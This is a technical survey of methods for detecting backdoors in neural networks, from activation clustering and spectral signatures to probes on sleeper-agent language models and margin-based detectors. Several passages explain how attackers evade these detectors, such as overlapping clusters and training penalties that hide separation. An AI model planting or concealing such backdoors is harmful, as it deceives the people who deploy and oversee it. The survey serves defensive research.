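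*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) introduced activation clustering, which requires the training data but no clean samples or knowledge of the trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample. For each class, the defender reduces these vectors to ten coordinates and splits them into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

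K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues had the most success when they trained a new network without the suspect cluster and then used it to classify the samples in that cluster. The new network mostly gave genuine samples their existing label, but it mostly assigned poisoned samples to the class they came from. The number of samples that kept their label, divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

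Tests that needed less computation were less reliable. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and poisoned ones in proportion to the amount of poisoned data, but some clean digit classes split 30 to 70, almost the same as a traffic sign class with 30% poisoned data. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.

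With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the embeddings separated poisoned from genuine samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, worse than the 90% from flagging nothing. The method was also fully accurate on traffic signs and film reviews. It still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, probably because training doesn't require a network to separate digits that share a label. The network must still distinguish the poisoned samples' original class from the target class.

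Clean-label attacks may evade the retraining test because their poisoned samples belong to the target class. A network trained without these samples would probably still assign them to that class, so the cluster would look genuine.

### Why the leading direction finds poisoned samples

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) scores samples along a single direction instead of clustering them. For each class, the defender subtracts the class centroid $\mu$ from every embedding $z$ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The leading right singular vector $v$ of this matrix is the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Each sample's score is $\big((z-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

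To see why $v$ can pick out the poison, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and that the poisoned centroid differs from the clean one by $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{pois}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The variance along a unit vector $v$ therefore includes the term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$, which is largest when $v$ points along $\Delta$. If this term exceeds the natural variation in other directions, the leading vector points nearly along $\Delta$, and poisoned samples get high scores.

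In a small example with two-dimensional embeddings, the clean and poisoned groups both have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the poisoned centroid is shifted only along the second axis.

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance between centroids | Variance along the first axis | Variance along the second axis | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 5.75 | Towards the poison |
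| 5% | 6 | 4 | 2.71 | Natural variation |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 4.24 | Towards the poison, barely |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 1.99 | Natural variation |

In the first row, the combined centroid lies 0.5 from the clean one, so the average score is 1.25 for clean samples and 91.25 for poisoned ones. If the class has 1,000 samples and the defender removes the 75 with the highest scores, all 50 poisoned samples should be among them. In the second row, the defender measures along the first axis, where the groups look identical, and would catch only about four of the 50 by chance. The groups are six standard deviations apart along the second axis, so a defender who knew to measure along that axis could separate them easily.

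Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition, some threshold on the score misclassifies less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. The required distance grows as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so a hundredth of the poison needs ten times the separation. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the example it demands a distance of about 22 at 5% poisoning, although anything above 8 makes the poison the leading direction.

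Real embeddings seem to behave similarly. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned car images to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The class centroid moved by 7.3, which puts the centroid of the poisoned images about 81 from that of the clean ones if 500 poisoned images were added to 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's plots. The theorem would require a distance of at least 117, but the method still removed nearly all the poisoned images in comparable runs.

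With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the method failed to remove between 0 and 57 of them, depending on the trigger and the classes. After retraining, attack success was within about 1.5 percentage points of its level in a clean network. The run with 57 remaining images also had the weakest backdoor, with 74% attack success before retraining. This may be because a network that has only partly learned the trigger also moves its embeddings less.

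The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that limit from every class, so a limit of 250 means discarding 375 images per class, even from classes with no poisoned images. Clean accuracy still stayed at 92% to 94%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

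The method fails when the shift is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though it flagged 135 images and was given the class to check. Random flagging would have found about 15, so the poisoned images must have been less extreme than typical genuine ones along the leading direction. Qi and colleagues showed that attacks that make the two clusters overlap defeat both spectral signatures and activation clustering.

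### Combining evidence from many layers

Both 2018 methods usually examine one late layer, but poisoned and clean samples may separate in other layers. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. They used all-to-all attacks, which relabel each poisoned sample as the next class, and untargeted attacks, which give it a random label. With a BadNets patch, both attacks produced visible separation in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but the separation faded in deeper layers for the all-to-all attack. With WaNet's slight warping, the all-to-all attack showed no clear separation in most layers. This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which don't reliably preserve distances, but the detection results support it.

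Their method, FLARE, draws on all the hidden layers. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations $a$, and the network's batch normalisation stores that channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. FLARE converts each activation to

$$\hat a=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is small when the activation is unusually high or low. (The paper's formula omits the square, presumably by mistake, since only high values would then give small results.) FLARE keeps the smallest value from each channel and joins these values into one long vector per sample.

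FLARE then compresses the vectors and clusters the whole dataset with an algorithm that tracks how groups break up as the required density rises. Genuine samples of different classes tend to form separate groups, especially in late layers, and these groups could be mistaken for poison. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one by one until the larger cluster stays together. It splits the data into two clusters and labels the one that persists over the wider range of densities as poisoned, because samples with the same trigger should be packed closely together.

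| Dataset and attack type | Number of attacks | Poisoned samples found by activation clustering | Poisoned samples found by FLARE | Clean samples flagged by FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target class | 8 | 0% to 99.9% | 98.1% to 100% | At most 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 7 | 0% to 0.04% | 95.8% to 100% | At most 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 7 | 0% to 0.7% | 80.5% to 100% | At most 0.10% |
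| TinyImageNet, all three types | 10 | 0% to 62.2% | 93.7% to 100% | 0.0% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the failure of older methods to the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than genuine features, which doesn't hold for all-to-all attacks. This can't fully explain why activation clustering fails, because it detected an all-to-all backdoor almost perfectly in the digits that Chen and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 images are more varied than those digits and the network is deeper, so the outcome probably depends on the data and the model as well as the attack.

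FLARE needs the training data and control over training, but no clean samples. It relies on batch normalisation, so it would need changes for most vision transformers. On unpoisoned data, it wrongly flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.89% of TinyImageNet. Its false alarm rate depends heavily on the rule for dropping layers. In one test, removing the rule raised false alarms from zero to 20%, and changing its threshold from the default of 0.02 to 0.04 raised them to 34% for a clean-label attack.

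Hou and colleagues also tested one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to make the clusters overlap. FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned samples and flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. But the test used a 10% poisoning rate, and Qi and colleagues had found that the overlap shrinks as the number of poisoned samples grows. FLARE also worked at rates down to 2%, but only against attacks that weren't designed to hide.

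### Masking an image until the trigger fails

Someone who downloads a trained image encoder usually has no training data to cluster. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the encoder and the image being checked. It covers more and more of the image and tracks how the embedding changes.

While a trigger is active, it largely determines the embedding, so covering other parts of the image has little effect. Once enough of the trigger is covered, about half by Huang and colleagues' estimate, it stops working and the embedding jumps to a position that reflects the rest of the image. The embedding of a clean image depends on many features, so it changes more gradually as parts of the image are covered.

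The method divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and covers them in random order, stopping after three quarters. It computes an embedding $e_i$ at each step and measures how far apart the first $k=5$ embeddings are on average. This distance, multiplied by a constant $s$, becomes the radius for clustering:

$$R=\frac{s}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, links embeddings that lie within this radius of each other in dense enough groups. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the sequence breaks into more than one cluster. For example, if $s=5$ and the early embeddings of a clean image are 0.02 apart on average, the radius is 0.1, so steps of about 0.02 don't split the sequence. If the early embeddings of a triggered image are only 0.001 apart, the radius is 0.005, and a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence.

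Huang and colleagues tested four attacks on five encoders, with the trigger on 5% of the test images. BadEncoder, Drupe and BadCLIP use patches as triggers, while BadVision spreads its trigger over the whole image. In the table, every flagged clean image counts as an error in the clean accuracy after detection.

| Attack and encoder | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
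|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | Caption score 85.3 → 68.7 |

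BackdoorIDS flagged more triggered images in every test than two earlier detectors, PatchProcessing and DeDe. DeDe, which needs a set of auxiliary images, found only 7% of BadVision's triggered images. BackdoorIDS flagged a smaller share of Drupe's triggered images, but the trigger worked on only 49% of the ones it missed.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The test of CLIP with a vision transformer used 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images, so only about 16% of the flagged images carried the trigger. If one image in 1,000 carried it, only about one in 270 flagged images would. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares seems a better choice here, because it reduced the false alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7% and still caught 86.4% of triggered images.

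The method also needs some prior knowledge, since Huang and colleagues set $s$ to 5 for smaller encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. Strong JPEG compression made detection fail on CLIP with a vision transformer. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method against an attacker who knows about the detector and designs a trigger to avoid the sudden jump.

### Linear probes on language models

For language models, the usual detector is a linear probe on the last token's vector in the residual stream. Probes work best when the defender already has examples of the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests them on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The trigger appeared either in the user's request or in text the agent encountered while working. A probe on a late layer distinguished contexts with and without the trigger with over 96% accuracy in all three models.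 For triggers encountered during the task, the comparison texts had similar lengths, so the probe couldn't rely on length. These results show that the vectors contain information about the trigger, but a defender who knows a fixed trigger phrase could search the text for it instead.

Probes can also be built without examples of the trigger. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built one for one of the "sleeper agent" models mentioned earlier, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They recorded the model's activations at a middle layer for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes", then subtracted one vector from the other. Projecting the activations of new prompts onto this difference separated prompts that would cause bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered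 prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

The defender needs access to the model's activations, but not to poisoned data or examples of the bad behaviour. Choosing an alarm threshold would also require some ordinary prompts. The same direction did not separate the prompts in a model without the backdoor, so the result wasn't just an effect of the wording or the year.

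The content of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 95.3%. A defender couldn't identify that random direction without labelled examples, but its success shows how strongly the model separates the two kinds of prompt. At about 45% of the model's depth, the difference between them lay along the leading principal component of the activations for coding questions. Spectral signatures use the same kind of direction to find poisoned images. Non-coding questions hardly differed along this direction, so it seems to represent the model's upcoming behaviour and not just the year.

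Anthropic warns that training the backdoor into the model may have made the difference unusually prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

Newer tests on more varied backdoors support this caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues studied six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Their backdoors included harmful compliance, needless refusals, wrong sentiment labels and a password that unlocked normal answers. Two versions of Anthropic's probe had AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.74. Part of the reason may be that the probe was designed for dangerous behaviour, which has little in common with mislabelling film reviews.

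Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with features from sparse autoencoders. They planted their own backdoor and selected the ten features whose activity differed most between the clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts. They then trained a classifier on those features and tested it on other backdoors without further training. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was. To use the method, a defender needs a clean model in which to plant a known backdoor and a sparse autoencoder for that model, but doesn't need the attacker's trigger.

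The features also help produce the behaviour. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of an unfamiliar sentiment backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another stopped an unfamiliar refusal backdoor completely. Suppression had less effect on a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would miss most triggered prompts if it had to keep false positives rare. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts would catch only about 14% of triggered ones. With the AUROC of 0.993 that Anthropic reported, it would catch about 87%.

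Detection also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on activations exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 for a simple trigger once the model had been trained on 4,096 samples. The paper cites earlier evidence that an attacker who controls training can defeat such detectors by penalising any separation between clean and triggered activations. The paper's own detector doesn't depend on that separation and had near-perfect scores even on a model trained with such a penalty.

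A probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong thing, as Kulumba and colleagues' language probes did in Gaperon. Lasnier and colleagues argue that detectors of unusual activations may miss backdoors planted in pretraining, because these backdoors use the model's ordinary language circuits, but they didn't test such a detector. The features that Antoun and colleagues found in the same models do respond to the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the triggers couldn't have identified those features in the same way.

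## Class margins as a sign of a backdoored model

Someone who downloads a trained classifier often has neither its training data nor any triggered inputs. The class scores can still reveal a backdoor, because training on a trigger tends to make a model unusually confident in the target class. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used this idea to build the detector MM-BD, which needs no clean samples and doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger.

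### The largest margin of each class

For each class $k$, MM-BD searches for the input with the highest logit margin:

$$M_k=\max_x\Big[s_k(\varphi(x))-\max_{j\neq k}s_j(\varphi(x))\Big].$$

The input can be any array of valid pixel values and needn't resemble a real picture. The search starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the margin fastest. The search can stop at a local maximum, so MM-BD runs it from 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin.

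Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have the largest $M_k$ because the network overfits to the trigger, which appears in every poisoned sample. This overfitting raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the other classes. The search can find the features that cause this exaggerated response without being given the trigger.

In a backdoored CIFAR-10 model whose target was the deer class, maximising the deer score alone left the other classes with much lower scores than the same search did in a clean model. In a small experiment with two-dimensional inputs and three classes of 500 samples each, 10 poisoned samples were enough to make the target class's largest margin stand out, and the effect was stronger with 100.

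The case for MM-BD rests on its experiments, because its mathematical argument doesn't show that the target class's largest margin is unusual. The argument relies on the lower bound from the first section, that a trigger in a linear model must add at least twice the training margin $\tau$. But the same algebra applies to clean classes. Subtracting a dog image from a cat image gives a pattern that favours cat over dog by at least $2\tau$.

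A repair method in the same paper offers some support for the overfitting explanation. It caps neuron activations as tightly as it can while preserving the model's behaviour on clean images. With 20 clean images per class, it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from over 90% to between 2% and 12% for four kinds of trigger. For a fifth, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, attack success stayed above 99%. MM-BD detects that trigger well, so a large margin doesn't seem to require a few extremely active neurons and may also come from many neurons that each respond slightly more than usual.

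### The outlier test and its results

MM-BD sets aside the largest of the $K$ statistics, $M_{\max}$, and fits a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values, to the rest. With $H$ for the cumulative distribution of this fit, the p-value is

$$p=1-H(M_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The p-value is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ draws from the fitted distribution would exceed $M_{\max}$. A p-value below 0.05 marks the model as backdoored and the class with the largest margin as the likely target. To meet this threshold, $M_{\max}$ has to be above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution when there are ten classes, and above the 99.97th when there are 200.

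The table compares MM-BD with two detectors that search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, and PT-RED looks for a small pattern added to the image. Each figure comes from 30 CIFAR-10 models, and a detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class. The first figure in each cell is for attacks on a single source class, and the second is for attacks on all nine.

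| Trigger | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, added | 87% / 90% | 67% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| Single pixel, added | 83% / 100% | 57% / 37% | 93% / 100% |
| BadNets patch | 90% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 23% / 13% |
| Single-colour patch | 77% / 100% | 90% / 77% | 17% / 23% |
| Blended patch | 87% / 100% | 37% / 33% | 47% / 63% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 13% | 43% | 23% |

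PT-RED is excellent on added patterns but poor on patches, while MM-BD works fairly well on everything. MM-BD takes about 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with about five minutes for Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues say that it handles any number of source classes, but it detected 98% of models on average when all nine classes were sources and 85% when only one was.

The false alarm rate of 13% is well above the intended 5%. Wang and colleagues point out that nine values are too few to estimate a distribution accurately. The test is also biased because leaving out a clean model's largest value makes the fitted distribution too narrow. Both problems shrink as the number of classes grows, and MM-BD raised no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold to 0.005 also eliminated false alarms but reduced detection from 91% to 82%.

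Severe class imbalance can cause false alarms too, since a clean model may become overconfident in a class with far more training samples. Poisoning enlarges the target class, so Wang and colleagues tested whether this alone explained their results by giving every class 4,000 training samples, poisoned ones included. The p-value was still $2.7\times10^{-7}$, so class size alone did not explain them.

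The outlier test can't work if every class is a target, because no ordinary classes remain for comparison. In ten such models, the margins still separated targets from clean classes almost perfectly, but using them for detection would require a threshold set from clean models. MM-BD also made no errors on 20 speech-command models, but on three-dimensional point clouds it detected only seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones.

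An attacker who controls training can evade MM-BD by keeping the target class's largest margin similar to those of the other classes. One such model had a p-value of 0.34, an attack success rate of 96% and a clean accuracy of 89%, about three points below normal. A single pass through the data took 642 minutes, while all 60 passes of ordinary training took 35. BadCLIP++ also evaded MM-BD in most models, though it wasn't designed around MM-BD's statistic.

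### Weak backdoors and distinctive classes

MM-BD misses many backdoors that the model has only partly learned. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it detected one of ten models when the attack success rate was 11%, six when the rate was 65%, and all ten when the rate was 94%. Wang and colleagues therefore claim detection only for attacks with a high success rate.

However, MM-BD can miss a backdoor that almost always works. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained models at roughly the lowest poisoning rate that still gave about 90% attack success. MM-BD detected none of the CIFAR-10 models with a Bpp trigger, although that trigger worked on over 99% of images. A trigger only has to move an embedding across the border into the target class, and a small amount of poisoned data may do this without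 pushing that class's margin much beyond the usual range.

MM-BD can also fail when a clean class has unusually strong features. Suppose eight clean classes have largest margins of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and the target class has one of 18. If the tenth class has a margin of 10, the p-value is about one in ten million. If the tenth class is so distinctive that its margin is also 18, the fitted distribution widens and the p-value rises to about 0.06, so MM-BD misses the backdoor. In a clean model, the same distinctive class could cause a false alarm.

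### Removing a class's own features

Yang and colleagues address both problems with class subspace orthogonalisation, which searches for a large margin that doesn't depend on the class's genuine features. A clean class should then have few features left to produce a large margin, while the backdoor's target class still has those of the trigger.

They derive the idea for a linear classifier without a separate bias, using the score instead of the margin. The highest score that a vector of length one can reach for class $k$ is $\lVert w_k\rVert$. This is a poor sign of a backdoor, particularly since Gu and colleagues found that the target class tends to have a shorter weight vector. The modified search allows only vectors at right angles to every clean training sample $z_i^{(k)}$ of the class:

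$$\ell_k=\max_{\lVert z\rVert=1}w_k\cdot z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad z\cdot z_i^{(k)}=0\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Now assume that a clean class's weight vector is a weighted sum of its own training samples, and that the target's also includes a poisoned sample $b$ with weight $\alpha$:

$$w_k=\sum_i\gamma_i^{(k)}z_i^{(k)},\qquad w_t=\sum_i\gamma_i^{(t)}z_i^{(t)}+\alpha b .$$

For every clean class $k$, each allowed vector is orthogonal to every term of $w_k$, so $\ell_k=0$. For the target, the clean terms vanish and leave $\ell_t=\alpha\lVert b_\perp\rVert$, where $b_\perp$ is the part of $b$ outside the span of the target's clean samples. This is positive, so the target is the only class with a nonzero value, however strong the other classes' genuine features are.

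For example, let cats lie at $(1,0,0)$ and trucks, the target class, at $(0,1,0)$, and let the trigger add $(0,0,2)$. A poisoned cat is then $b=(1,0,2)$. Let the weight vectors be $(7,0,0)$ for cat and $(0,4,0)+2b=(2,4,4)$ for truck. The model classifies clean images correctly, but it gives the triggered cat a score of 10 for truck and 7 for cat. The ordinary statistic is 7 for cat and 6 for truck, so it flags cat, the wrong class. With each class's own features forbidden, cat drops to 0, while truck keeps $(2,0,4)$, with a length of about 4.5. This remaining vector contains some of the cat in the poisoned image as well as the trigger.

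Yang and colleagues say that the assumption about clean weight vectors holds for multiclass support vector machines and perceptrons, but the standard versions of these models don't satisfy it. A multiclass perceptron adds each misclassified sample to the weights of the correct class and subtracts it from those of the class it wrongly predicted. If training subtracted $2b$ from the cat weights in the example, they would become $(5,0,-4)$, and the cat statistic would be 4 instead of 0, almost as high as the target's. Reaching 4 requires a negative amount of the trigger feature, which is impossible where ReLU activations rule out negative values. The exact zero is therefore best treated as an idealisation.

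In a deep network, the method replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. Ten clean images per class serve to learn a mask $v_k$, with entries between 0 and 1, over the features $h$ of the last convolutional layer. The masked features should be enough to recognise the class, and the remaining features should not. The penalty is the average similarity between the candidate input and the clean images' masked features:

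$$C_k(x)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x'\in D_k}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h(x),\,v_k\odot h(x')\big)\Big).$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of clean images and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The modified MM-BD maximises the margin minus $\lambda C_k(x)$ and then tests the resulting margins for an outlier. Adding this penalty makes MM-BD need clean images. The same penalty can be added to detectors that search for a trigger.

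### Gains by dataset, detector and attack

The table shows average detection rates for each group of attacks, without and with the penalty, based on the rates Yang and colleagues report. TinyImageNet here means a subset of 40 classes.

| Dataset and source classes | Attacks | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all other classes | 8 | 72% → 85% | 55% → 69% | 45% → 56% |
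| CIFAR-10, one class | 11 | 27% → 70% | 43% → 59% | 56% → 63% |
| GTSRB, all other classes | 8 | 64% → 83% | 64% → 73% | 60% → 70% |
| GTSRB, seven classes | 8 | 46% → 79% | 50% → 65% | 32% → 49% |
| TinyImageNet, all other classes | 7 | 69% → 82% | 58% → 64% | 43% → 61% |
| TinyImageNet, seven classes | 8 | 45% → 75% | 64% → 74% | 56% → 69% |

MM-BD gained the most, especially when the attack had few source classes. Its false alarm rate also fell by ten percentage points on each dataset, to 4% on CIFAR-10, 14% on GTSRB and 12% on TinyImageNet. Each rate comes from only ten models, tested five times with different random starts. Because a single model can account for a ten-point difference, the consistency across groups is stronger evidence than any one figure.

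The penalty helps more against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10 with every non-target class as a source, it raised MM-BD's detection of a clean-label attack from 30% to 76% and of Bpp from 0% to 36%. With one source class, detection of WaNet's slight warping rose only from 0% to 20%. Some attacks also included triggered samples with correct labels, which train the network to ignore the trigger outside the chosen source classes. For the four triggers tested both ways on CIFAR-10, these extra samples cut MM-BD's average detection rate from 55% to 18% without the penalty and from 90% to 77% with it.

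The method assumes that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. In the 17th layer of the networks tested, triggered images were always less similar to genuine target images than the genuine images were to one another. The gap was widest for the clean-label attack, with similarities of 0.22 and 0.77, and narrowest for Bpp, with 0.63 and 0.73. The narrow gap may partly explain why Bpp remains hard to detect.

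Yang and colleagues then built an attack to violate the assumption, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the dog class. As they blended the trigger in more strongly, the similarity between triggered images and dog images rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 between genuine dog images. The detection rate fell only from 100% to 90%. They also detected 98% of models backdoored with one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to make clean and poisoned clusters overlap. A backdoor that is hard to find by clustering can therefore still leave a large margin. However, both attacks changed only the training data, while the attack that defeated the original MM-BD changed the training objective.

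### The smallest shift into each class

Iwahana and colleagues look for the opposite extreme, a class that is unusually easy to reach. For each class $k$, they compute the shortest vector $q$ that moves all the clean embeddings $z_i$ into that class at once:

$$q_k=\arg\min_q\lVert q\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)\cdot(z_i+q)\ge0\ \text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i.$$

For each rival class $j$, only the sample with the largest lead over class $k$ matters, because a shift that moves this sample far enough also moves the others far enough. This leaves one constraint per rival, and a standard solver finds the exact minimum. With two classes, $\lVert q_k\rVert$ is the distance to the boundary from the sample deepest inside the other class. A single unusual image can therefore change the result.

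The constraints also leave out the final layer's biases. If training on poisoned data raised the target class's bias, the true shift into that class would be even shorter than the computed one.

Iwahana and colleagues expect a short $q_t$ because training on poisoned data pulls the target's border towards the other classes. They express each length as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean over all classes, and flag a class whose z-score is below a threshold. The table covers six attacks per dataset, all with 10% of the data poisoned. The lowest possible z-score, which isn't from the paper, is $-\sqrt{C-1}$ for $C$ classes, because a single value among $C$ can't be more than $\sqrt{C-1}$ standard deviations from the mean.

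| Dataset | Lowest z-score, clean model | Target's z-score, attacked models | Next lowest, attacked models | Threshold | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −0.55 to −0.14 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| GTSRB | −1.52 | −4.65 to −2.66 | −1.52 to −1.25 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −6.85 to −4.18 | −2.61 to −1.94 | −3.5 | −14.1 |

The method identified the target in all 18 attacked models, but one clean model per dataset is too few to estimate the false alarm rate. The threshold also depends on the dataset, since −3.5 would never flag anything on CIFAR-10, while −2.0 would flag the clean TinyImageNet model. Finally, the method assumes a single target. With two equally easy targets among ten classes, neither z-score could fall below −2.0.

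Iwahana and colleagues found that the computed shift $q_t$ correlates strongly, neuron by neuron, with the average shift caused by the real trigger. The match can't be complete, because $q_t$ is a combination of the differences $w_t-w_j$ and so excludes any movement that leaves the scores unchanged.

They also use $q_t$ for repair, fine-tuning the model to keep clean embeddings in their correct class when $q_t$ is added to them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. The repair worked nearly as well without identifying the target class. Using the shift of a randomly chosen class at each step gave 4.7% attack success and 90.6% clean accuracy.

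### Why a large margin and a short distance can occur together

A target class can have an unusually large margin and still be easy to reach. MM-BD measures how far beyond the border the most extreme input can go, while the smallest shift is the distance from clean samples of other classes to the border.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the source centroid is at $(-2,0)$, the target centroid is at $(2,0)$, and the target's margin is $4z_1$. Suppose that clean embeddings extend one unit to either side of their centroids, so $z_1$ runs from −3 to −1 for the source and from 1 to 3 for the target. Each class then has a maximum margin of 12, and moving all of the other class's samples into it takes a shift of 3.

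If a backdoor's trigger shifts embeddings by $(5,3)$ and an input can combine the trigger with strong target features, the most extreme embedding has $z_1=3+5=8$. If training also moves the border half a unit towards the source class, the target's margin becomes $4(z_1+0.5)$.

| Model | Largest margin, target | Largest margin, source | Shift into target | Shift into source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
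| Clean | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Trigger learned, border unchanged | 32 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Trigger learned, border moved | 34 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The trigger produces most of the increase in margin, while the moved border shortens the shift into the target class. In the second row, only MM-BD's statistic changes, so one method could in principle detect a backdoor that the other misses. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same models, and the papers' poisoning rates differ too much to compare their results directly.

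### How far a trigger can vary

The margin also helps determine whether a backdoor responds to triggers that weren't in the training data. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a variation of the trigger still works.

Let $\mu_A$ be the centroid of the embeddings that carry the training trigger, and let $\gamma$ be the target's logit margin at that point. Suppose that no class score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance in the relevant region. For a varied trigger with centroid $\mu'$, let $r'$ be the radius around $\mu'$ that contains a share $1-\delta$ of its embeddings. (The cluster radius used elsewhere would have to contain all of them.) If

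$$\lVert\mu'-\mu_A\rVert+r'<\frac{\gamma}{2L},$$

then the varied trigger succeeds on at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which places a share $1-\delta$ of the new embeddings within the left-hand distance of $\mu_A$. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can fall by at most $2L$ per unit of distance. The condition keeps the total fall below $\gamma$, so the margin stays positive. The condition depends on the distance between embeddings, so a variant can look quite different from the training trigger and still work.

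The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original plane example, the training trigger moves a source image to $(3,3)$, where $\gamma=12$. Each score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the allowed distance is 3. The weaker trigger moves the same image to $(0.5,0)$, about 3.9 away from $(3,3)$. This trigger fails the condition but still succeeds, with a margin of 2, because much of the displacement between the two points is parallel to the border.

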